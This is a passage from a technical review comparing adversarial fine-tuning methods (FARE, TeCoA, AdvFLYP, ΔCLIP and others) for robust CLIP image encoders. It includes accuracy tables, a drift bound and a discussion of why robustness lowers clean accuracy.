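The proof uses the fact that the change in cosine is at most the distance between the two image embeddings once both are scaled to length 1. Rescaling divides the drift by the length and adds a correction for any difference in length. That difference can't exceed the drift, so the two parts together give the factor of 2. The bound is loose. For an embedding of length 10 and a drift of 1, it allows the cosine to change by 0.2, but the drift rotates the embedding by at most about 5.7 degrees, which changes the cosine by at most about 0.1.

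The proof also holds when the two embeddings come from different images. If the fine-tuned encoder embeds an attacked image and the original encoder embeds the clean image, the drift is the distance whose square FARE minimises.

The theorem guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only when the leading class is ahead by more than twice the bound, because two cosines can move in opposite directions. In the toy example, "cat" led "dog" by 0.16, but a bound of 0.2 requires a lead of more than 0.4. Even a prediction that stays the same can still be wrong, because the fine-tuning target includes the original model's mistakes.

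Above all, the theorem takes the drift as given. It doesn't show that training makes the drift small, least of all on kinds of image absent from the training set. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the mean squared drift on 500 ImageNet validation images. On clean images it was 32.7 for FARE-2 and 47.6 for FARE-4, against 236.9 for TeCoA-2 and 292.7 for TeCoA-4. Under attack at 4/255 it was 81.9 for FARE-4 and 903.8 for the original CLIP. FARE clearly limits the drift, as intended, but a squared drift of 32.7 is a drift of about 5.7. At the illustrative length of 10, the bound would be 1.14, far too loose to protect any prediction. The theorem explains why the loss is sensible, but the evidence that it works has to come from measured accuracy.

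Small embedding drift also does not guarantee that a model keeps its correct predictions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, which proposes the competing method TRAG, measured both on 15 zero-shot datasets. With embeddings scaled to length 1, FARE had the smallest squared drift under attack of all the published methods tested, at 0.194, but kept only 39.70% of the original model's correct predictions. PMG-AFT, which matches class probabilities rather than embeddings, had almost twice the squared drift (0.381) but kept 42.58%.

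The paper attributes this to squared distance penalising drift equally in every direction, while class decisions depend much more on some directions than on others. An attacker can concentrate the little remaining drift in the directions that matter. TRAG therefore penalises drift more heavily in directions where the text encoder's output moves when its input varies slightly. It kept 46.26% of the correct predictions, although its drift (0.271) was larger than FARE's.

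### Accuracy on ImageNet and 13 zero-shot datasets

The main comparison in the FARE paper covers five versions of ViT-L/14. The attack was APGD, run for 100 iterations with each of two losses, cross-entropy and targeted DLR, on 1,000 images per dataset. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 2/255 and at 4/255, in per cent. The cells for the original CLIP give only clean accuracy because its robust accuracy was at most 0.1% everywhere.

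| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA-2 | FARE-2 | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (training set) | 74.9 | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3 | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6 | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3 | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3 |
| Caltech101 | 83.3 | 80.7 / 70.2 / 57.4 | 84.8 / 73.0 / 46.6 | 78.4 / 69.7 / 60.9 | 84.7 / 76.7 / 64.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 / 22.2 / 6.5 | 70.5 / 26.0 / 4.8 | 37.9 / 17.9 / 8.4 | 63.8 / 30.0 / 12.7 |
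| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 / 63.7 / 31.0 | 89.5 / 60.3 / 25.9 | 79.6 / 59.7 / 37.1 | 77.7 / 57.3 / 34.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 60.7 / 35.0 / 17.8 | 69.1 / 35.6 / 13.9 | 50.3 / 33.7 / 21.5 | 56.5 / 36.5 / 20.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 44.4 / 27.0 / 14.7 | 50.0 / 26.7 / 11.7 | 38.0 / 26.5 / 16.4 | 43.8 / 28.3 / 17.3 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 26.1 / 12.8 / 7.7 | 25.4 / 6.2 / 0.5 | 22.5 / 8.0 / 6.6 | 18.3 / 12.8 / 11.1 |
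| FGVC Aircraft | 31.8 | 14.0 / 5.8 / 1.1 | 26.7 / 5.9 / 0.6 | 11.8 / 5.0 / 2.1 | 22.0 / 8.2 / 2.6 |
| Flowers102 | 79.2 | 51.8 / 27.6 / 9.8 | 70.6 / 31.2 / 7.1 | 38.4 / 24.1 / 12.4 | 58.1 / 31.3 / 12.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9 | 80.1 / 58.8 / 36.7 | 85.5 / 56.5 / 25.6 | 74.3 / 59.2 / 41.9 | 80.2 / 61.6 / 40.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 / 45.2 / 32.8 | 59.7 / 38.3 / 22.5 | 54.2 / 43.0 / 34.2 | 56.7 / 41.6 / 30.9 |
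| PCAM | 52.0 | 49.9 / 40.0 / 16.0 | 50.0 / 41.9 / 17.2 | 50.0 / 48.8 / 44.0 | 50.0 / 50.2 / 50.2 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 / 69.7 / 50.3 | 91.1 / 68.3 / 27.9 | 76.1 / 68.0 / 55.2 | 87.1 / 72.4 / 50.7 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 96.1 / 88.7 / 69.2 | 98.5 / 90.1 / 61.7 | 93.4 / 86.7 / 74.3 | 96.0 / 89.6 / 74.4 |
| **Average, 13 zero-shot datasets** | 73.1 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 |

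FARE is about seven points more accurate than TeCoA on clean zero-shot images at either training budget. Most of the gap comes from tasks that require fine distinctions, such as identifying car models, aircraft and flowers. TeCoA is more accurate on ImageNet itself because it was trained on that dataset's labels, which FARE did not use, so TeCoA is the better choice for a user who needs only ImageNet's classes.

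FARE-2 scores 5.9 points higher than FARE-4 on clean images but 11.9 points lower under attack at 4/255, where it also trails TeCoA-2 by 6.5 points. At 2/255, its training budget, it is level with TeCoA-2. ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255 show the same pattern. FARE and TeCoA nearly tied at 1/255 (38.0% and 38.2%), but at 2/255 FARE fell to 20.1% and TeCoA only to 26.6%. TeCoA's loss keeps decreasing as the correct class's lead over the others widens, which probably gives it some margin against attacks larger than those used in training. FARE can at best restore the lead that the original CLIP had.

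FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 means little, because almost all of it comes from PCAM. Without that dataset, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. PCAM has two classes, and FARE-4 scores 50% on it with or without an attack, which is what an encoder would score by giving the same answer for every tissue sample. The 3.6-point lead at 2/255 is more reliable, because FARE-4 leads on 11 of the 13 datasets.

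FARE loses the most clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs. Accuracy drops from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE-2 and to 18.3% with FARE-4, which is no better than with TeCoA. This dataset accounts for nearly half of FARE-2's average drop in clean accuracy. Removing the labels from the training loss evidently doesn't help with images so unlike those in the training set.

Later re-runs support FARE's lead in clean accuracy, but it was not consistently the most robust method. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance* reports averages over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, with training and test budgets of 2/255. On ViT-L/14, FARE reached 69.06% clean and 45.03% robust accuracy, ahead of both TeCoA (64.12% and 39.99%) and PMG-AFT (63.85% and 43.40%). On ViT-B/32, its clean accuracy was three points higher than PMG-AFT's, but its robust accuracy was 2.65 points lower. On RN101, an older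 convolutional encoder, it trailed PMG-AFT by more than seven points in robust accuracy.

The same tests include AGFT, which takes its targets from the original model's softened class probabilities instead of hard labels. On ViT-B/32, AGFT's accuracy was within a point of FARE's on clean images and more than four points higher under attack. TRAG beat AGFT and FARE on both measures, though TRAG's developers ran the tests.

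### The encoder inside LLaVA

LLaVA answers questions about images and writes captions for them. It passes the output of CLIP's image encoder through a small connecting network into a language model. Both the connecting network and the language model were trained on the original CLIP's output, so they would work poorly with an encoder that produced very different embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues put each fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA-1.5 7B without retraining anything else.

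| Test on clean images | CLIP | TeCoA-2 | FARE-2 | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 98.4 | 109.9 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 57.1 | 71.1 | 48.6 | 61.6 |
| VQAv2, general questions | 74.5% | 66.9% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| TextVQA, reading text in images | 37.1% | 24.1% | 31.9% | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The caption scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. FARE-2 loses less than three points on general questions. Even FARE-4 scores higher than TeCoA-2 on all four tests, although it was trained against larger perturbations. The largest loss is in reading text, where FARE-4 scores about a quarter lower than the original model. The ranking was the same with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

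FARE's loss does not guarantee this success. It constrains only one output of the encoder, the summary embedding used for classification, while LLaVA uses the outputs for all the image patches from one layer earlier. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including every output in the loss, but this took more memory and compute and brought no improvement.

### Web captions in place of labels: AdvFLYP

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) present AdvFLYP, which learns from captions instead of class labels. They drew one million image-text pairs at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. AdvFLYP resumes CLIP's pre-training on these pairs, except that an attacker alters the images and the text encoder stays frozen.

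With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between attacked image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, and $\tau$ for the factor that multiplies the cosines, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ji}}}\right]$$

AdvFLYP's loss is lower when each image matches its own caption better than the other 255 captions in the batch, and each caption matches its own image better than the other images. The attack raises this loss for the whole batch, so the change to one image depends on the others. Unlike FARE, AdvFLYP needs a text for every image. It also used some labels indirectly, because training stopped when robust accuracy on the labelled Tiny-ImageNet had not improved for ten epochs.

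The full version of AdvFLYP adds two regularisation terms, one on probabilities and one on embeddings. Both use reference points like PMG-AFT's, keeping the output of the encoder being trained for an attacked image close to its output for the clean image and to the frozen encoder's output for the attacked image. The results below are averages over 14 zero-shot datasets for ViT-B/32, trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested with AutoAttack.

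| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.84% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

AdvFLYP beats TeCoA on every measure. Adding the embedding tie alone raised AdvFLYP's clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and barely changed its robustness. Adding the probability tie alone raised accuracy under attack by 2.46 points but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

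FARE's row is harder to believe because it shows FARE trailing TeCoA by 11 points at 1/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found a tie at that budget and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance* reported FARE slightly ahead (38.66% against 38.43%). A likely cause is that Xing and colleagues used two PGD steps in the training attack, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ten. Two steps may be too few for FARE in particular, because its attack starts close to the point where the distance is smallest and the gradient weakest.

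The TRAG paper compares FARE and AdvFLYP after training both on CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images. FARE had higher clean and robust accuracy than AdvFLYP on CLIP and two similar models. On CLIP, FARE reached 59.37% clean and 30.14% robust accuracy, compared with 57.00% and 28.98% for AdvFLYP. There is good evidence for choosing AdvFLYP over TeCoA, but not for choosing it over FARE.

Xing and colleagues credit both the web data and the contrastive loss. Their own controls point mainly to the captions:

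- With ImageNet images and ordinary class prompts, a contrastive loss did slightly worse than TeCoA under AutoAttack (31.23% against 32.17%).
- When a language model had written a description of each ImageNet image, the same kind of training, with both ties added, reached 36.93%.
- Web pairs brought this up to 37.74%.

So about four fifths of the gain over PMG-AFT came without any web images. This fits the argument behind QT-AFT that detailed text gives the encoder more to protect than a class name does. Web images do seem to lower clean accuracy less. In a trial without attacks, fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs barely changed the zero-shot average (from 62.03% to 62.14%), while fine-tuning on the same number of labelled ImageNet images lowered it to 60.46%.

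Increasing the number of pairs from 100,000 to one million also raised the full version's accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points and its clean accuracy by about two, and neither had levelled off. The million-pair run needed only one A100 graphics card. Clean accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT still fell from 38.32% to 24.43%, below FARE's 28.74%.

### Adversarial pre-training at web scale

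If more captioned images help, an alternative is to skip fine-tuning and attack the images throughout pre-training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Double Visual Defense* with a model they call ΔCLIP. They first trained a text encoder on clean data and froze it. They then trained an image encoder from scratch on attacked images from DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-caption pairs, using both the original captions and synthetic ones.

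To save compute, training began with small images and weak attacks.

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. It processed over 2,000 times as many images as FARE's two epochs on ImageNet, though most had a quarter as many pixels.

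Wang and colleagues tested with the same two APGD losses as the FARE paper, but on a different random sample of images. The zero-shot averages below are calculated from their results on nine datasets that are not ImageNet variants.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
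| TeCoA-4 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE-4 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

On these figures, ΔCLIP more than doubles FARE-4's robust accuracy on the nine datasets and matches the original CLIP on clean images. The most striking result is on Stanford Cars, where an attack at 4/255 lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy only from 91.7% to 88.0%, but lowers FARE-4's from 63.8% to 12.7%.

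It is uncertain how much of this comes from adversarial pre-training itself. ΔCLIP uses ViT-H/14, which is larger than the ViT-L/14 encoders of FARE and TeCoA and runs at a higher resolution. It also had different training data, an additional captioning loss and a perturbation budget of 8/255 in the last stage. Wang and colleagues didn't include an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same data, which might well have scored higher than ΔCLIP on clean images. They therefore showed little or no loss in clean accuracy relative to OpenAI's smaller model, but not relative to an ordinary model trained with the same resources. Still, a larger encoder alone can't explain the robustness, since CLIP's size gave it no protection in earlier tests.

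Their tests also found large losses for FARE on datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues had not used. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because standard models misclassify them, clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 40.6% with FARE-2 and to 23.7% with FARE-4. ΔCLIP scored 46.1%, about the same as an ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION-400M (46.5%), so its shortfall may be due more to its training data than to the attacks used in training. Even at this scale, ΔCLIP was still weak on satellite images. It scored 37.8% on clean EuroSAT images and 5.0% under attack, compared with 11.1% under attack for FARE-4.

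ΔCLIP can't directly replace the encoder in an existing LLaVA because it wasn't trained to match the original CLIP's embeddings, so Wang and colleagues trained a new LLaVA with it. That model scored 75.9% on VQAv2 and 45.1% on TextVQA with clean images, about a point less on each than a LLaVA with the original encoder at the same resolution. In the same tests, a LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 67.8% and 27.1%.

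## Why adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy for several reasons. The training images are usually few and of one kind, and TeCoA's loss uses only one list of class names. Making an encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes also makes it lose some real detail, and it loses more as the changes it must tolerate get larger. No published experiment isolates each cause, but a few comparisons come close.

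### Narrow training data

The most useful comparison is with fine-tuning on unattacked images. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP this way on Tiny-ImageNet and compared the result with their retrained versions of FARE, PMG-AFT and TeCoA, which used a training budget of 1/255. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for some of their datasets.

| Dataset | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | FARE | PMG-AFT | TeCoA |
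|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (training set) | 57.64 | 77.06 | 73.63 | 66.85 | 70.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12 | 84.90 | 74.44 | 70.69 | 64.61 |
| STL-10 | 96.40 | 94.49 | 91.72 | 88.56 | 87.40 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.02 | 42.11 | 38.68 | 25.44 | 20.91 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 20.10 | 14.04 | 10.86 | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| Flowers102 | 65.46 | 53.37 | 47.98 | 37.00 | 36.80 |
| Food101 | 83.88 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 36.61 | 29.98 |
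| EuroSAT | 42.59 | 27.64 | 21.88 | 18.53 | 16.58 |
| **Average, 16 zero-shot datasets** | 61.51 | 55.80 | 51.02 | 42.30 | 40.25 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 5.7 points and TeCoA lowered it by 21.3, so a little over a quarter of TeCoA's loss appears even without adversarial examples in training. Food101, EuroSAT, Flowers102 and Stanford Cars account for about three fifths of the loss from ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose small pictures of animals and vehicles look much like Tiny-ImageNet's, fell by only 0.2 points.

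In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points, with Tiny-ImageNet left out of the average. But TeCoA lowered it by only 13.4 points, so the share of TeCoA's loss that also occurs when fine-tuning without an attack is 43% rather than 27%.

The split is only indicative for other reasons too. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels combines two causes, narrow data and a fixed list of class names. The losses in accuracy also don't simply add up. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the encoder's weights further from the original CLIP during training than ordinary fine-tuning did, so the same narrow dataset can do more harm when the images are attacked.

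FARE should be compared with the original CLIP rather than with the control, because without an attack its training loss starts at zero and the weights never change. None of FARE's 10.5-point drop in clean accuracy would therefore have occurred without the attacks.

Training on a larger and more varied dataset seems to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. The original TeCoA checkpoint was trained on ImageNet, also with two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, it averaged 50.3% zero-shot accuracy, 13.8 points below CLIP's 64.1%. The loss after training on Tiny-ImageNet was 21.3 points, but the test datasets differ, so the comparison is rough.

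ImageNet has about thirteen times as many images as Tiny-ImageNet and five times as many classes, and its images are larger. Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes and resolution of 64 by 64 pixels probably matter more than its number of images, although the training settings may also have differed. In the AdvFLYP trial without attacks, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images, as many as Tiny-ImageNet contains, and the model lost only 1.6 points.

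### One list of class names

TeCoA-2 raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered its average clean accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets by 13 points. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which uses fixed text embeddings and doesn't constrain how an image's similarity to any other text changes.

Fine-tuning with TeCoA on ImageNet can remove distinctions that ImageNet's labels don't make. ImageNet has a class for airliners but none for particular models, so TeCoA's loss is just as low if photographs of two different airliners have the same embedding near the "airliner" prompt. If a feature that distinguishes the two models also makes one look slightly more like a warplane, dropping that feature lowers the loss. The encoder is then less accurate when a user gives it the names of aircraft models as prompts.

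The pattern of losses fits this explanation. TeCoA-2 lost an average of 4.5 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain artworks and drawings of ImageNet classes. It lost an average of 14.5 points on the other eleven datasets, although most of those contain ordinary photographs, which look more like the training images.

FARE-2 provides a second check because it was trained on the same images with the same budget but without class names. On Stanford Cars, FARE-2 lost 7.4 points and TeCoA-2 lost 27.8, so the class list seems to explain most of TeCoA's loss there. The class list can't explain the loss on EuroSAT, where FARE-2 lost just as much.

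If the fixed prompts lower clean accuracy, richer text should help. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) generates the training attacks with enriched descriptions instead of plain class prompts, and reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. Captions had a similar effect in AdvFLYP's controls.

TeCoA's loss also leaves the length of the embedding free, because it depends only on cosines. For an original embedding $u$ and a fine-tuned one $v$, with an angle $\theta$ between them, the squared drift has two parts:

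$$\|v-u\|^2=\big(\|v\|-\|u\|\big)^2+2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

One part of the squared drift comes from the change in the embedding's length and the other from its rotation. For an embedding of length 10, doubling the length gives a squared drift of 100 and changes no zero-shot prediction. Rotating it by 60 degrees at the same length also gives a squared drift of 100, but would probably change most predictions.

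On clean images, the mean squared drift of the embeddings is 236.9 for TeCoA-2 and 32.7 for FARE-2. These figures combine changes in length and direction, but zero-shot classification depends only on direction, so the gap is weaker evidence about classification than its size suggests. Both changes matter for a language model that takes in the raw embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into OpenFlamingo, which, like LLaVA, answers questions and writes captions. Its average clean score on four tasks fell from 53.0 with CLIP to 51.4 with FARE-2 and 46.4 with TeCoA-2. They point out that retraining the part that connects the encoder to the language model could correct a change in length, but they see no easy way to correct the distortion around class names.

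### Lost sensitivity to small changes

To resist an attack, an encoder has to respond less to small changes in pixel values. Xing and colleagues measured this response by adding random noise $n$ to an unattacked image and dividing the resulting drift by the length of the embedding:

$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

A $\tau$ of 0.2 means that the noise moved the embedding by a fifth of its length. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered $\tau$ "by orders of magnitude", and Xing and colleagues believe this is the main way fine-tuned encoders become robust. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered $\tau$ somewhat. FARE remained more sensitive to noise than TeCoA and PMG-AFT, and in the same tests it had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than either.

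Low sensitivity to noise is a likely by-product of adversarial fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove robustness. $\tau$ reflects the average over all directions, whereas an attacker looks for the steepest one. For small noise $n$, the drift is roughly $Jn$, where $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's slopes (how fast each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel value). If each noise value is drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, the expected squared drift is $\epsilon^2/3$ times the sum of all the squared slopes. The difference between average and worst-case sensitivity can be large. In the original CLIP, random noise of 4/255 hardly affects accuracy, but an attack of 1/255 destroys it.

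Schlarmann and colleagues' drift figures give a rough check against real attacks. An attack at 4/255 moved the original CLIP's embeddings by about 30 (the square root of 903.8). FARE-4's embeddings were about 9 from the original CLIP's clean embeddings when attacked, and about 7 from them when clean. By the triangle inequality, the attack moved FARE-4's embeddings by at most about 16, which is a large reduction but not one of orders of magnitude.

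The change seems to begin very early in the network. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares CLIP with FARE and TeCoA layer by layer and finds that they differ clearly in the first layers. When CLIP's layers were replaced step by step with fine-tuned ones, robustness soon stopped rising, and the patch-embedding layer and first attention block mattered most. Detail that these layers discard never reaches the later ones. The result suggests that much of the change in the later layers may be unnecessary, which would leave room for gentler fine-tuning.

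Whether the encoder has to discard a detail depends on the detail's contrast. For example, a badge on a car might differ from its background by 50 brightness levels, and a faint surface texture spread over the whole image by only two. An attack of 1/255 can weaken the badge by 2% and the texture by half. An attack of 4/255 can weaken the badge by 8%, but it can replace the texture with its exact opposite. A robust encoder can therefore keep using the badge but can't rely on the texture, however informative the texture is in unattacked images.

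Accuracy should therefore fall most on tasks that depend on faint or small features, and it does on the fine-grained datasets. In Xing and colleagues' tests, TeCoA kept 91% of CLIP's accuracy on STL-10, where the classes are as different as aeroplanes and cats, but only 56% on flower species, 40% on car models and 26% on aircraft models. FARE, which stays more sensitive, kept 73%, 74% and 54% on those three.

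Drift in the image embeddings could also explain these figures, even if no detail was lost. The prompts for two similar car models have similar embeddings, so the right answer usually wins by a narrow margin, and any drift can change the result. Even ordinary fine-tuning, which makes CLIP hardly more robust, lowered clean accuracy by 12 points on flowers and 10 on cars. Training a new classifier on the fine-tuned encoder's frozen embeddings could separate the explanations. If the classifier could tell the car models apart, the embeddings would still contain the detail, and only their match with the prompts would have worsened.

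Captions show the loss of detail more directly. For an unattacked photograph of two horses in the snow, LLaVA mentioned both horses with the original CLIP encoder, but only one with either TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in an image. LLaVA's mean F1 score, which reflects both missed and invented objects, was 84.5 with CLIP, 80.8 with FARE-2 and 75.9 with TeCoA-2. In one example, LLaVA with TeCoA-4 missed a plainly visible group of people.

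### Larger training budgets

A larger training budget forces the encoder to ignore larger changes to the image, and clean accuracy falls further. The table gives the average zero-shot clean accuracy in per cent at each training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on 13 datasets, while Xing and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet and tested on 16.

| Tests | Method | No fine-tuning | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
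|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | FARE | 64.1 | 60.5 | – | 48.6 |
| | TeCoA | 64.1 | 53.1 | – | – |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | FARE | 73.1 | – | 67.0 | 61.1 |
| | TeCoA | 73.1 | – | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| Xing and colleagues | FARE | 61.51 | 51.02 | – | 46.17 |
| | PMG-AFT | 61.51 | 42.30 | – | 37.58 |
| | TeCoA | 61.51 | 40.25 | – | 35.57 |

Raising the perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount for every method. With ViT-L/14, going from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered it by 5.9 points for FARE and 5.8 for TeCoA. In Xing and colleagues' tests, going from 1/255 to 4/255 reduced it by between 4.7 and 4.9 points for all three methods.

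FARE's lead of about seven points over TeCoA in clean accuracy hardly depends on the budget. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, it was 7.4 points even at 1/255 with the smaller encoder. The simplest explanation is that training on class names lowers clean accuracy by about seven points at any budget, and that resisting attacks lowers it by about three more for each brightness level.

Extending a straight line through FARE's two ViT-L/14 results to an attack budget of zero gives a clean accuracy of 72.9%. This is almost exactly the original CLIP's 73.1%, as expected, because FARE's loss should leave the encoder unchanged when there is no attack. The same calculation for TeCoA gives 65.8%, about seven percentage points below CLIP, which suggests that part of its accuracy loss doesn't depend on the attack budget. Two results are weak evidence for a linear trend, and with ViT-B/32 FARE lost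 closer to four percentage points per level of budget. Still, halving TeCoA's attack budget during training would probably recover only part of the lost clean accuracy.

FARE's results on Tiny-ImageNet don't fit, because the same line would start about nine points below the original CLIP. Narrow training data may explain this, but the retrained FARE is also a doubtful baseline. Its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet rose by 16 points, although it was trained only to match the original CLIP's embeddings. The training attack at 4/255 may also have been weak, since the standard training attack used by Xing and colleagues takes two steps of 1/255, which together move a pixel value by at most 2/255.

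On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger budget raised robust accuracy under a PGD attack at 4/255 by 3.5 points for TeCoA, 3.7 for PMG-AFT and 2.2 for FARE. Clean accuracy fell by more than this for each method.

Wang and colleagues found that a larger budget leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Both sets of results above contradict this as a general rule, but Wang and colleagues tested only a selection of datasets, which might explain their finding. In Xing and colleagues' full results, the larger budget slightly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for all three methods. On ImageNet, Food101 and Oxford Pets, it lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 13 points. An average with enough weight on the CIFAR datasets would show no drop. It isn't clear why these two datasets are exceptions. One possible reason is that their images are small and contain little fine detail to lose, but Schlarmann and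 colleagues' encoders lost 8 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 when the budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255.

Language models that use the encoder also score lower with the larger budget, but the drop varies by task. LLaVA's POPE score fell from 80.8 with FARE-2 to 76.3 with FARE-4. On science test questions that come with an image and a written explanation, accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 62.3%, perhaps because the text contains much of the information needed to answer.

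### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

These losses might all be failures of current training, or they might be partly unavoidable. Papers on CLIP often treat the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as an established fact. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, for example, cites Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two can conflict even with unlimited data.

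One argument for why adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy relies on features that are weak individually but reliable together. Suppose a model has to assign an image to one of two classes. One strong feature points to the right class 95% of the time, and the attacker can't alter it. There are also 10,000 weak features. Each has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right class and random variation with a standard deviation of 1, so each is nearly useless alone. But their sum has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

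If the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06, the mean of the sum becomes −300, and the classifier that relies on it is right about once in a thousand images. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is nearly five points lower than that of the classifier using the weak features, and more training data wouldn't help, because the best features for unattacked images are the ones the attacker can reverse. The faint texture in the car example is one such feature.

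TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers, starts from a simple identity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{error under attack}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attack to succeed. At 4/255, the original ViT-L/14 has a clean error of 26.9% and a boundary error of 73.1%. These figures are 38.9% and 28.7% for FARE-4, and 45.8% and 22.3% for TeCoA-4. TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 have almost the same robust accuracy, but TeCoA-4 makes more mistakes on clean images and fewer additional ones under attack.

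TRADES trains on the clean error plus a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked predictions. As Xing and colleagues note, a hyperparameter sets the balance between the two terms. PMG-AFT's $L_{\text{clean}}$ is a similar penalty, and adding it raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. But the identity holds for any classifier and doesn't imply that one part has to grow when the other shrinks.

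In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, however, Yang and colleagues (2020) argued that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images, because images of different classes are far enough apart. Suppose that any two images of different classes differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in at least one pixel value. An attack changes each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, so the attacked image is still more than $\epsilon$ from every image of another class. A rule that assigns each input to the class of the nearest real image would then always be right, with or without an attack.

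With a budget of 4/255, this condition requires a difference of more than eight levels in at least one red, green or blue value. Photographs of two different objects almost always differ by far more. The overlapping classes in the example with weak features don't satisfy the condition, so the dispute is about whether photographs resemble that example or data with well-separated classes.

The argument extends to FARE. If no two images are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, an encoder could give every permitted version of an image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. FARE's loss would then be zero, and clean accuracy would match CLIP's. But this shows only that such an encoder exists. Using the rule based on the nearest real image would require having every image in advance, and a network of limited size has to learn a substitute from a sample.

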